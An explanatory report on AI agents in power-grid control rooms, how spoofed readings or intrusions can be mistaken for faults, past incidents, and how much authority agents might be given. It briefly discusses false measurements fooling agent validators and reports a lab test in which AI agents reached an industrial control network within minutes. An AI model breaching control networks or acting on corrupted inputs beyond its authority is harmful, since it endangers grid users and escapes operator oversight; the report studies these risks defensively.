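# How autonomous grid-control agents should act when a fault might be an attack

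## How a power grid is run and where AI agents fit in

A grid-control agent is software that uses AI to monitor a power grid and to propose or carry out actions on it. Such an agent will eventually encounter an anomaly, which is an unexpected reading or event whose cause is not yet known. The cause could be a broken sensor, an intruder in the grid company's computers, or someone deliberately sending the control room a false measurement. The agent or its human supervisor often has to act before anyone knows the cause. What to do to the grid in the next few minutes depends mostly on whether the reading is true, while whom to alert, which computers to isolate and what to report depend on whether somebody meant harm. These two questions need different evidence, and one may be answered days before the other.

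### Balance, overload and cascade

A grid consists of power plants, high-voltage transmission lines that carry electricity over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines that bring it to customers. Because the grid stores very little electricity, generation has to match consumption at every moment. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that Chinese power companies now use AI to make this balancing easier.

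A mismatch between supply and demand changes the grid's frequency. Generators in conventional power plants spin in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles a second (hertz) in Europe and China and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the missing energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. A surplus raises it. Small deviations happen all the time, but a large drop makes power plants disconnect to protect themselves, which deepens the shortage.

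Imbalance usually has an innocent cause. *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner's account from the Swiss grid company Swissgrid, lists wrong forecasts of weather or consumption, sudden changes at power plants and exceptional flows across borders. Such causes can still produce severe imbalances. During the Texas cold spell of February 2021, demand peaked at 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 in a typical winter and 67 in an extreme one, according to Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. Operators (the people in the control room with authority over the grid) kept the system from collapsing by cutting off power to millions of customers.

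Current heats a power line, and a hot line stretches, sags and may touch a tree, so engineers give each line a rating that limits how much it can carry. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) defines a line as in violation when the power through it, S, or the current, I, exceeds the maximum (S > S_max or I > I_max). Voltage must also stay between a minimum and a maximum.

Electricity spreads over every available path according to physics, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. When a path is lost, the flow shifts to the others at once. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each rated for 100 megawatts and carrying 60. If a storm takes one out, the other carries 120. If that line then disconnects too, its load moves to lines further away, some of which may overload in turn. Engineers call this a cascade, and it can black out a region within minutes.

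To prevent this, the N-1 rule requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major element. The two lines in the example break the rule although neither is overloaded. The operator has to reduce their combined flow to 100 megawatts before anything fails, usually by redispatch, which means changing the output of power plants or batteries to relieve a line. Control-room software checks for such cases by removing elements one at a time from a model of the grid and recalculating the flows.

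That check depends on accurate measurements. If one of the two meters shows 40 megawatts when its line carries 60, the software calculates a total of 100 and passes a grid in which one storm could start a cascade, unless another measurement exposes the error. Planning for one loss at a time is reasonable against weather and wear, because two large elements seldom fail independently within the same few minutes. It is less adequate against a person who can choose to disconnect several.

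### Who acts, and how fast

Protection relays act fastest, with no control room involved. A relay disconnects equipment within fractions of a second when it detects danger, such as a short circuit, and it normally uses measurements taken at or near its own location. Automatic frequency control works over seconds. Power plants adjust their output within seconds of a change in frequency, and a central program sends plants and batteries new targets every few seconds to restore the balance between supply and demand. Over minutes, operators redispatch plants, open and close lines, and telephone other control rooms.

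An agent on the operators' time scale therefore acts after the relays have already responded. It has to decide what to do about an outage that has already happened, and it usually has time to compare a suspicious reading with others before acting on it. An agent inside frequency control has much less time to do this.

Nearly everything the operator knows comes through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that carries measurements to the control room and commands back to equipment. The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, which process new data every few seconds (Choi, Jain and colleagues, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, 2024). State estimation software then combines these many imperfect measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. Because SCADA carries both readings and commands, an intruder who has reached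 the part that delivers readings may be close to the part that delivers commands.

Kroposki describes the operator's work using a model from psychology called recognition-primed decision. When an alarm comes in, the operator recognises a situation, recalls a similar case, tests a response in a simulation and then issues an instruction. This is a sensible way to work under pressure, but it leads operators towards familiar explanations, and most have seen far more failed sensors than intrusions.

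The number of alarms adds to the difficulty. Kroposki puts a flood of alarms at about 1,000 an hour. Dispatchers of the distribution grid in Shenzhen, a city of more than 17 million people, receive 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day, according to *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报).

### What agents do in the laboratory

Some grid-control agents learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The agent acts on a simulated grid, receives a reward when the grid stays within its limits and a penalty when it does not, and over many rounds comes to favour the actions that led to rewards. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes research on such agents for frequency control, battery dispatch and line switching. Researchers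 have also compared them in the "Learning to run a power network" competitions, and the HADREC project, described in a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), applied reinforcement learning to emergency control.

Stewart and colleagues worry that a badly trained agent, or one that receives hostile inputs, could push a real grid past its limits. Training on a realistic simulator with built-in safety constraints helps, but only as far as the simulator resembles the grid, and they describe good grid models as a challenge in themselves. An agent trained only on genuine measurements has also had no practice with false ones.

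Other agents use a large language model to run ordinary engineering software. The best-known American example is eGridGPT, introduced in 2024 by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The laboratory presented its first report on eGridGPT as the first research on language models for control-room decisions. eGridGPT connects a language model to a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that receives live measurements, and gives the operator recommendations.

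Kroposki's slides include a mock-up of its alarm tool. When measurements from many substations stop, the tool offers to restart the communication link. When lines overload, it offers to recalculate the flows, and when frequency falls, it offers to redispatch. It waits for a yes or a no each time. The substations may be silent because of a broken link, which a restart would fix, or the silence may be an early effect of an intrusion. The mock-up has no step for checking whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

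By June 2026 the alarm tool ran on computers at the laboratory or utility, without a cloud service. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) identifies three obstacles to wider adoption: a grid obeys physical laws, while a language model produces probable outputs; extreme events may be missing from the model's training data; and confidentiality agreements keep most grid data from developers.

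Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* is a set of cooperating agents that advises operators in plain language. One agent schedules generation. Another takes weather forecasts, simulates a hurricane and looks for equipment that might fail. Language models sometimes invent plausible numbers, so *GridMind* takes every numerical result from established engineering tools. Its developers tested it on standard grid models with several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found the answers consistently correct.

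Grid-Agent, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2025, goes further toward control, though only in simulation. It divides the work among five agents:

- A topology agent reads the layout of the grid and lists the violations.
- A planner, which is the language model proper, proposes a series of actions. Its instructions tell it to try switching lines first, then batteries, and to cut customers' supply last.
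- An executor applies the plan to a copy of the grid.
- A validator recalculates the flows and reverses the plan if it made matters worse.
- A summariser explains the result to people.

The researchers tested six language models on three small standard networks, in scenarios with up to 29 simultaneous violations. Four of the models resolved every scenario, while the two smallest resolved 63% and 44% of them. The quickest model took under six seconds on average and the larger ones more than sixteen, which is fast enough for work that operators do in minutes. These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. The networks' size is a more lasting limitation, since the largest had 69 nodes and a transmission grid has thousands. The models were also allowed to choose where to install a battery, which no one can do during an emergency.

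GridMind and Grid-Agent both use a language model to propose actions and conventional software to do the arithmetic. This safeguard catches invented numbers and plans that would not work, but not false measurements. Grid-Agent's validator tests each plan on a copy of the grid state the planner used, so if a spoofed reading had corrupted that data, the plan and the test would both be wrong in the same way. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this, but they say a live system would need trials under adversarial conditions, human oversight and a period in which the agent only advises.

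### What grid companies run in 2026

An agent that advises gives its proposal to an operator, who carries it out with the usual controls. An agent that acts after approval prepares the command and sends it once the operator agrees. An agent that acts alone sends the command without asking, and people review the results afterwards. Advising adds a check that may be missing when the operator only presses a key to approve, because entering a command personally means going through its details again.

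Most grid companies now use AI agents for advice. *迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026), published in Zhejiang Daily, describes Guangqing, a system used by the local power company in Hangzhou. On 6 August 2026, during a long heatwave, demand in one district was climbing and a substation was at risk of overloading. The head of the dispatch team typed in the problem and received a map of the load with a plan for supplying the area by other routes. The dispatchers issue the orders themselves, and the team head estimates that the plans save at least half an hour over working them out by hand.

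California's grid operator, CAISO, uses agents to review requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the pilot in 2025, when staff were testing its four agents separately because they expected AI systems to make things up. The system has since gone live. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and that human reviewers keep the final decision. The figures deserve some caution because Khuhro is an executive at the company that sells the system.

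Agents that act after approval are harder to find. The clearest example is a mock-up of eGridGPT with yes-or-no prompts.

Some grid-control systems already act alone on narrow tasks. The clearest case is Swissgrid's Optimizer, which automatically decides how much balancing energy Switzerland needs, picks the cheapest offers from suppliers and activates them. It began as an advisory tool, but operators hardly used it, partly because using it took time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to get it used more. Between January and May 2025 the company turned the tool into an autopilot, and operators now check its results regularly. Advice that takes time to follow creates pressure to automate, even when nobody has decided in principle that the machine should act alone.

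On local distribution grids, automatic systems also reroute power around damage. Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana, whose AI system uses smart-meter data and has reportedly prevented 536 outages, some by rerouting power. In Shenzhen, a language model called Lingxi had been in service for a year by September 2026. This year it became part of the automatic restoration system for 10-kilovolt equipment, and power now returns in 1.5 minutes on average. 科技日报 does not specify how much of the switching the model decides. Lingxi also checks switching orders in under twenty seconds, a task that took a dispatcher about thirty minutes.

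Lingxi's alarm filtering may matter more here. It removes signals it classes as invalid or minor before they reach the dispatcher, whose daily load has fallen from about 750 alarms to under 50. On most days, this means the dispatcher misses fewer alarms. But the early effects of an intrusion can also look minor, and hiding them amounts to a decision about their cause, even though the filter never operates a breaker.

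None of these companies describes a language-model agent that switches high-voltage transmission lines on its own authority, and several say they do not want one. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, writes that the company is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) listed forecasting tools as in use and language-model support for operators as a possibility. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission companies, asked the European Commission for mechanisms to ensure that AI supports operators without displacing their oversight. Records are also a practical obstacle. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who doubts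 that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

The trend is still toward giving agents more authority. In *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, 朱 (2026) reports a plan from South China University of Technology. It starts with specialised assistants for tasks such as accident analysis, then extends them across several control-room desks, and ends with layered agents that dispatch the grid under human supervision. The researchers require N-1 checks and a way for people to take over throughout.

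### What can lie behind a strange reading

An unintended failure of equipment, software or communications is a fault. (Engineers also use the word more narrowly, for a short circuit.) An attack is a deliberate attempt to disrupt the grid or mislead those who run it. Within that division, five causes cover most anomalies:

- Equipment failure: a device has worn out, drifted or broken.
- Software error: a program handles correct data wrongly, often after an update.
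- Human error: someone has made an honest mistake, such as entering a wrong setting.
- Cyberattack: someone has deliberately interfered with the computers or communications that serve the grid.
- Spoofed reading: someone has deliberately made a measurement false, either through a cyberattack or by tampering with the meter itself.

The last two overlap but are not the same. An intruder who disrupts a substation's computers may leave a reading frozen at its old value without caring what the reading shows, and someone with access to a meter cabinet can falsify a reading without entering any computer.

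Stewart and colleagues note that detection software trained on normal patterns can flag a new event without identifying its cause. They give the example of a short circuit, which could come from a squirrel or a physical attack. Ordinary data errors are also common. ERCOT found that wrong input data caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

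Suppose a meter shows 110 megawatts on a line rated for 100, while the true flow is 80. An operator who believed the reading would naturally redispatch, which costs money and may needlessly load another line more heavily. The line needs no relief, so the right physical action is to leave its flow alone whatever made the reading false, although the repair depends on the cause.

| Cause of the high reading | What corrects it | What may remain |
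|---|---|---|
| The sensor has drifted | A new sensor | Other sensors of the same age |
| An update changed how software scales the value | Corrected software | Other meters with the same update |
| A technician entered a wrong setting | The right setting | Other meters set in the same visit |
| An intruder disrupted the substation's computers | Removing the intruder and restoring the computers | Other computers the intruder reached |
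| Someone is deliberately falsifying the value | Ending that person's access and restoring a trusted meter | Other readings the same person can falsify |

Replacing a worn sensor corrects its drift but doesn't stop an intruder who alters the value somewhere between the meter and the control room, because the new sensor's correct measurement travels the same route. Worse, the intruder may stop for a while, so the reading looks normal and the company closes the case as a repair. If the company instead mistakes a worn sensor for an intrusion and cuts off the substation's communications, the control room loses every good reading from that site along with the bad one.

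An accurate reading does not rule out an attack either. Suppose the line really carries 110 megawatts because an intruder has opened a breaker on the line beside it. The operator has to relieve the overload just as if a storm had caused it, while someone else deals with the intruder, who may still be able to open another breaker.

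## Incidents whose cause was misread or disputed

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers on Ukraine's grid. Operators at a regional distribution company watched the cursor move across the screen and substations disconnect while nobody in the room touched the mouse. Two other companies lost substations within about half an hour. A US government team that interviewed the companies' staff reported that about 225,000 customers lost power. Crews restored supply within roughly six hours by driving out and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies were still working under constraints two months later.

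The operators knew almost at once that the attack was deliberate because they saw commands that none of them had given. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, but US prosecutors did not charge officers of Russian military intelligence until October 2020, nearly five years after the attack.

Poland's case was harder to see from a control room. On 29 December 2025, more than thirty wind and solar farms lost contact with the distribution companies that monitor them but kept generating. A month later CERT Polska, Poland's national computer incident response team, reported that attackers had damaged communication and control devices at the sites. The attackers also tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but security software stopped them and the heat stayed on.

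On a screen, this would look like a communications failure in bad winter weather. The eGridGPT mock-up would have offered to restart the link, which doesn't help when the device at the other end no longer works. Losing contact with thirty sites on one day is unusual, but a fault at a shared telecoms provider could also cause this. The damaged devices showed that the act was deliberate, but not who did it. CERT Polska pointed to one hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, and the security company ESET pointed to another.

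### A plant shutdown and a burnt-out pump

The best-known attack mistaken for a fault happened outside the power sector, at a Saudi refinery in 2017. The refinery's safety controllers stop the process when they detect danger, which is roughly what protection relays do on a grid. In June they shut down part of the plant. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later response, said in 2019 that the first investigators had attributed the shutdown to a mechanical problem, and the plant restarted.

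In August several controllers stopped the plant again. This time investigators examined them and found malware, since named Triton. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the intruders wanted to be able to disable the safety system, and their malware caused both shutdowns by accident.

Stopping the plant was right both times, whatever the cause. The mistake was restarting it after settling on the wrong cause. The refinery then ran for two months with intruders inside the equipment meant to prevent an explosion. The evidence may already have been in the controllers in June, but staff who think they have found a mechanical problem have little reason to look for malicious software.

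In November 2011, Illinois's state intelligence centre mistook an equipment failure for an attack after a water pump burned out near Springfield. A technician checking the control system's records found a login from a Russian address, dated five months earlier. Two days after the failure, the centre reported that foreign hackers had broken in and destroyed the pump, and the story soon reached the national press.

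The login belonged to a contractor who had checked the system while on holiday in Russia in June because the water district wanted his help. Nobody had phoned him to ask about it. About two weeks after the pump failed, federal investigators announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion. A US Senate subcommittee concluded in 2012 that almost everything in the first reports was wrong, except that a pump had burned out.

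That mistake did little harm, leading only to a federal team's visit and some days of alarming news. The pump had failed and the login had come from Russia, but the connection between them was a guess, and the five months between the two events should have cast doubt on it.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

A blackout can also look like sabotage when several safeguards fail on the same day. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a grid company in Ohio, stopped working. The operators did not know this and took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. When a neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had briefly tripped, they replied that they saw no sign of it. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected.

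The operators realised at about 15:42 that their alarms had failed. Shortly after 16:05 another line disconnected, and within minutes the cascade that followed cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The regional coordinator might have caught the problem earlier, but its state estimation was not working for much of the afternoon because an analyst had fixed an error in it and forgotten to switch the automatic runs back on.

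The joint US-Canadian task force published its final report in April 2004, nearly eight months after the blackout. It found that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the cascade. It also cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States 4 to 10 billion dollars. The task force looked for an attacker, partly because al-Qaeda had claimed responsibility, and found no evidence of one. The maker of the alarm software needed weeks of testing to find the flaw, which let two processes write to the same data at once.

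FirstEnergy's alarms had failed, but most of its measurements were still arriving. An agent that read the measurements directly would have seen the lines disconnect, whereas an agent that relied on the list of alarms would have missed this, as the operators did. Neither agent could have told whether a software flaw or an intruder had disabled the alarms.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving nearly 60 million people without electricity, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Rescuers evacuated at least 30,000 passengers from stranded trains. By the next morning, more than 99% of Spain's supply was back.

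Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) lists explanations that circulated within two days, before the data was available. Some people in the street and local politicians suspected a cyberattack. Several newspapers blamed renewable energy. News agencies reported a "rare atmospheric phenomenon", citing the Portuguese grid company REN, but REN later denied having said it.

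Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, announced the day after the blackout that it had found no intrusion into its control systems. The prime minister still refused to rule out any hypothesis, and Spain's top criminal court began looking into possible "cyber sabotage" (World Economic Forum, 2025). On 14 May the government ruled out an attack on Red Eléctrica itself, according to Spain in English's *Spanish government rules out that a cyberattack caused nationwide blackout* (2025). The government did not publish a wider finding until 17 June.

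The physical cause turned out to be excessive voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage. Power plants and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and lower the voltage.

Around midday, power began to swing back and forth across the Spanish grid. Operators followed the agreed procedure, which included connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. This calmed the swings, but it also left lines more lightly loaded and so raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides with which the European association presented its findings, gives the sequence that followed:

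- At 12:32:57, plants supplying 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
- One second later, 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces.
- By 12:33:21, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected as well.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more plants. Most wind and solar plants could not help control the voltage because they kept a fixed ratio of active to reactive power regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators had to connect the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use.

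As generation was lost, automatic equipment cut off customers, which is the normal remedy for a shortage. In this case, it reduced the load on the lines even more and may have raised the voltage. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) concludes that the automatic defences failed because they did not fit the problem, and that more of them would not have helped. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the first event of its kind in Europe's grid. An agent that had learned from earlier blackouts would have had no example of it, and an agent acting at the operators' speed could have done little in the last half minute.

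Some of the measurements did look suspicious. The committee traced the first large swing, at 12:03, to abnormal behaviour at a single installation. One plant in the south also controlled voltage differently from the other plants and from how it had behaved in an earlier surge. Tampering, a bad setting or a badly tuned controller could each produce both effects. Investigators had to search the computers to find out which was responsible.

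According to the Government of Spain (2025), more than 75 people in six teams searched Red Eléctrica, the control centres of other companies and the power plants. They interviewed staff and reviewed records from the seven days before the blackout, prioritising the last fifteen minutes. They found no sign of harmful software, unauthorised access or unexplained commands.

The Government of Spain limited that conclusion to the companies its teams had analysed. Some of those companies did not collect their activity logs in one place, and others logged less than the investigators wanted. A seven-day window could also miss an intruder who had finished preparing earlier, although commands sent on the day of the collapse should still have left traces. These gaps matter less because the voltage problem explains the collapse without an attacker. In October 2025, ENTSO-E board chair Damian Cortinas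 said that nothing in the organisation's findings pointed to a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The argument then moved to which company was to blame. The government's committee thought that too few plants had been scheduled to control voltage, that the scheduled plants had not controlled it properly, or both. A day later, Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) defended the company's planning and faulted the generators. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts published its final report on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. The panel found a combination of causes and declined to assign liability.

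Even that report is incomplete. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why some plants disconnected before the collapse, because their owners had no recordings of the fault. Many clocks were also far enough out of sync to obscure the order of events.

### Israel, 26 November 2026

At about eight in the evening on 26 November 2026, towns from the Haifa area to Beersheba lost power almost simultaneously. Power returned within about 20 minutes, and sooner in some places. *גם אצלכם? הפסקות חשמל חריגות באזורים נרחבים* (Cohen, 2026), which the news site Ynet published at 20:06 local time, already included the Israel Electric Corporation's explanation. The company said that a short circuit in the feed to a generating unit had caused customers to be disconnected automatically, and that backup units had then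 restored supply.

A simultaneous outage in distant towns can look coordinated even when it isn't. Perl (2026), in *Блэкаут в Израиле*, explains that when a large unit stops, automatic equipment cuts off customers in different places to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Perl also notes that no official had connected the Israeli outage with hackers.

There were still grounds to suspect hackers. On 9 November, residents of Tel Aviv had found leaflets from Handala, an Iranian hacking group, threatening Israel's energy supply. The Jerusalem Post's *Handala hacktivist group threatens Israel's water, power sites* reported that police and the security service Shin Bet had opened an investigation. But people had also suspected hackers after an outage in October 2020, and Israel's national cyber authority later confirmed that there had been no attack.

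The claim of a cyberattack spread after the company had given its explanation. On 27 November, the AI-powered news service Industrial Cyber Brief published *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026), which relayed a Times of India story with a question in its headline about whether Iran was responsible. The service rated the item "High" and advised readers to treat it only as an early signal. A day later, in *Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities* (2026), it raised the rating to "Critical" and told readers to act that day, while acknowledging that nobody had confirmed an attacker or a method. An agent that treated these ratings as evidence would have become more confident that an attack had occurred without learning anything new about the outage.

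As of early December, a fault is the most likely cause. The company's account fits what customers saw, and nobody has produced evidence of an intrusion. However, the public evidence for a fault is the company's own statement, and a company explaining its own outage has interests to protect, as in Red Eléctrica's dispute with the generators. The company has not named the power station or said how many homes were affected, and no independent investigation appears to have been published.

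### What settled each case

| Incident | Evidence that settled the cause | Available in the first hour? | What an agent would have known from grid or plant measurements alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Operators saw commands that none of them had given | Yes | Which breakers had opened |
| Poland, 2025 | Damaged devices and computer records | Probably not | Many sites had gone silent |
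| Saudi refinery, 2017 | Hostile software in the safety controllers | Perhaps present, but nobody looked | The plant had stopped |
| Illinois, 2011 | The contractor's explanation and the system's records | Yes, by telephone | A pump had stopped |
| Ohio, 2003 | Reconstruction of events and weeks of software testing | The alarm failure, yes; the flaw behind it, no | Which lines had disconnected |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Recordings from the grid and a search of company computers | Only in part | Voltage was rising and plants were disconnecting |
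| Israel, 2026 | None from an independent source so far | The company's explanation, yes | A generating unit had stopped and customers had lost supply |

An agent could have learned a fair amount from measurements about what had happened, but almost nothing about whether anyone intended it. The evidence on intent came from people who had watched the screens, from computer records, or from examining the insides of devices. An agent connected only to SCADA could not have obtained most of this evidence, however well it reasoned.

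A call to the contractor would have explained the Russian login in Illinois. In Ohio, a neighbouring company called more than an hour before the cascade about a problem that the operators' screens did not show. In Spain, however, no call could have established the cause within the hour, because the investigators needed recordings from many companies and some of those recordings did not exist.

Ukrainian crews could restore supply, and the Saudi plant could shut down safely, before anyone identified an attacker. In Spain, the right physical action was harder to find. Generation was visibly disappearing, but the usual remedy was suited to a shortage, not a voltage surge. An agent can have accurate readings and still misunderstand what the grid is doing.

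The table does not show how often an anomaly turns out to be an attack, because famous cases are a biased sample. Journalists and investigators pay attention to outages that are large, malicious or embarrassing, so the table omits the thousands of failed sensors that technicians diagnose correctly and replace. It also omits attacks that everyone still believes to be faults, and nobody can count those. The Saudi plant's June shutdown might still be recorded as a mechanical problem if the controllers had not stopped the plant a second time.

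## Deciding in advance what the agent may do alone

In most of these incidents, somebody had to act before anyone knew the cause. A company can allow for this by tying the agent's authority to the action rather than the cause. A rule such as "act alone on faults, ask a person about attacks" would fail because the agent would have to guess which it was facing. Before an incident, the company's engineers can work out whether staff could undo a given action and how long the grid could wait for it, and then decide who must approve it.

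### Authority by action

The table gives a cautious starting point for a transmission company. The times are rough, and each company would need to replace them with figures for its own grid.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Time available | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read measurements and records | Nothing on the grid changes | Rarely pressing | The company, once, when it grants access |
| Simulate an action on a copy of the grid | Yes, completely | Seconds to minutes | Nobody, provided the copy cannot send commands |
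| Recommend an action | Yes, until the operator acts on it | Minutes | The operator, by acting or declining |
| Redispatch within a band | Usually within minutes, at a cost | Minutes | The operator, who sets the band in advance and approves anything beyond it |
| Switch a transmission line | Often, but reconnection can fail | Minutes | The operator, each time |
| Disconnect customers | Supply can return, but some harm is permanent | Seconds if frequency is collapsing, otherwise minutes | Preset relays within seconds, otherwise the operator |
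| Change protection settings | Yes, but a wrong setting can stay hidden for months | Hours to days | Two protection engineers, with no write access for the agent |
| Separate part of the grid from the rest | Yes, once both sides are back in step | Seconds to minutes | Preset relays within seconds, otherwise the operator |
| Cut off part of the computer network | Yes, but the control room may lose readings meanwhile | Minutes | The operator and the security team together |

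The band for redispatch has to be small enough that a mistake does no serious damage. The two parallel lines in the earlier example are rated for 100 megawatts each, and their combined flow must not exceed 100 in case one fails. If they carry 85 together, the margin is 15. An agent that may move at most 15 megawatts cannot break the N-1 rule on these lines with one action, even if a false reading leads it to push power in the wrong direction. With a band of 20, the same mistake could bring the flow to 105. The operator has to calculate the margin from measurements it has good reason to trust.

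The band should cover the agent's total departure from the schedule that the operator last approved, not just the size of each action, because small steps add up. An agent whose only limit is 15 megawatts every five minutes could move 180 in an hour. If several agents work on the same grid, they need to share one band.

An agent should not assume it can always reconnect a line it has switched out, because the grid changes while the line is out. On 28 September 2003, Swiss operators tried to reconnect a line that had disconnected after a flashover to a tree, but the phase difference between the voltages at its two ends had grown too large. Less than half an hour later, almost all of Italy lost power.

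Protection settings are the clearest case for giving the agent no authority. The grid can usually wait days for a new setting, so speed is no reason to automate the change. A wrong setting may show no effect until the next short circuit, when the relay acts too late or disconnects healthy equipment. Relays also limit the damage from the agent's other mistakes, and an agent that could change their settings could weaken that protection. The intruders at the Saudi refinery wanted to be able to disable equipment that serves a similar purpose.

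### What official guidance and law require

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a voluntary guide published on 3 December 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Europe and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, in power grids and elsewhere.

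The agencies tell owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person taking part in the decision. That wording leaves room for some automatic action, such as redispatch within a band. They are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions," meaning decisions about the physical safety of people and property. On a grid, such decisions would include protection settings and probably disconnecting customers.

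One of their reasons is that language models can invent answers. Models have become more reliable in the year since this advice was given. A better model may also notice more contradictions between readings, but there are none to notice when all the readings agree on something false.

CISA and its partners also prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI standing access to that network. An agent that only reads, simulates and recommends can work this way. Someone who took it over could still give the operator bad advice, but would have no path for sending commands. The agencies note that some vendors now build AI into their equipment, and they want contracts to require vendors to disclose this and let the owner disable it. A company that writes an authority table for one agent should therefore check whether equipment it has already bought contains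 others.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the binding reliability standards for the North American grid. It has also published a non-binding white paper to inform companies about AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper describes a surge of research and new products, and a grid that is becoming more complex to run.

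NERC's cybersecurity standards are binding, but nearly all of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor prohibit it, according to a February 2026 post on Energy Central, a site for the power industry. Rules about who may access control systems, and how companies manage changes to those systems, still apply to an agent as they do to other software. NERC also requires companies to staff their real-time control desks with operators it has certified.

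The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Companies that build or use such systems will have to keep logs, manage risks and ensure that people can oversee and stop the systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure.

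The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, exempts a system already in service by December 2027 from the duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may not last long for an agent whose owner regularly replaces the underlying model and expands its tasks.

The regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only for optimisation, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does count. An agent that switches high-voltage lines would very probably count, but it is less clear whether an agent that only advises would. The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines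 clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as a narrow gateway, because a system must meet several conditions at once.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes a system that detects anomalies for an operator to check, one that warns the control centre of a coming outage, and one that only monitors cybersecurity. Some products could fit descriptions on both sides. An agent that interprets a strange reading and then proposes a redispatch seems closer to the high-risk example. Its owner would want logs and a way to stop it whether or not it is classed as high-risk.

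### Speed against spreading errors

The main argument for giving agents more authority is that people are too slow. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents took just over 16 minutes to reach an industrial control network in a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen.

Problems can develop faster than that even without an attacker. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert about large computing loads, such as data centres. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, explains in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) that large customers had cut their demand, and power had begun to oscillate, within seconds. This left "little or no room for real-time responses." The alert lists seven actions that companies must take in advance.

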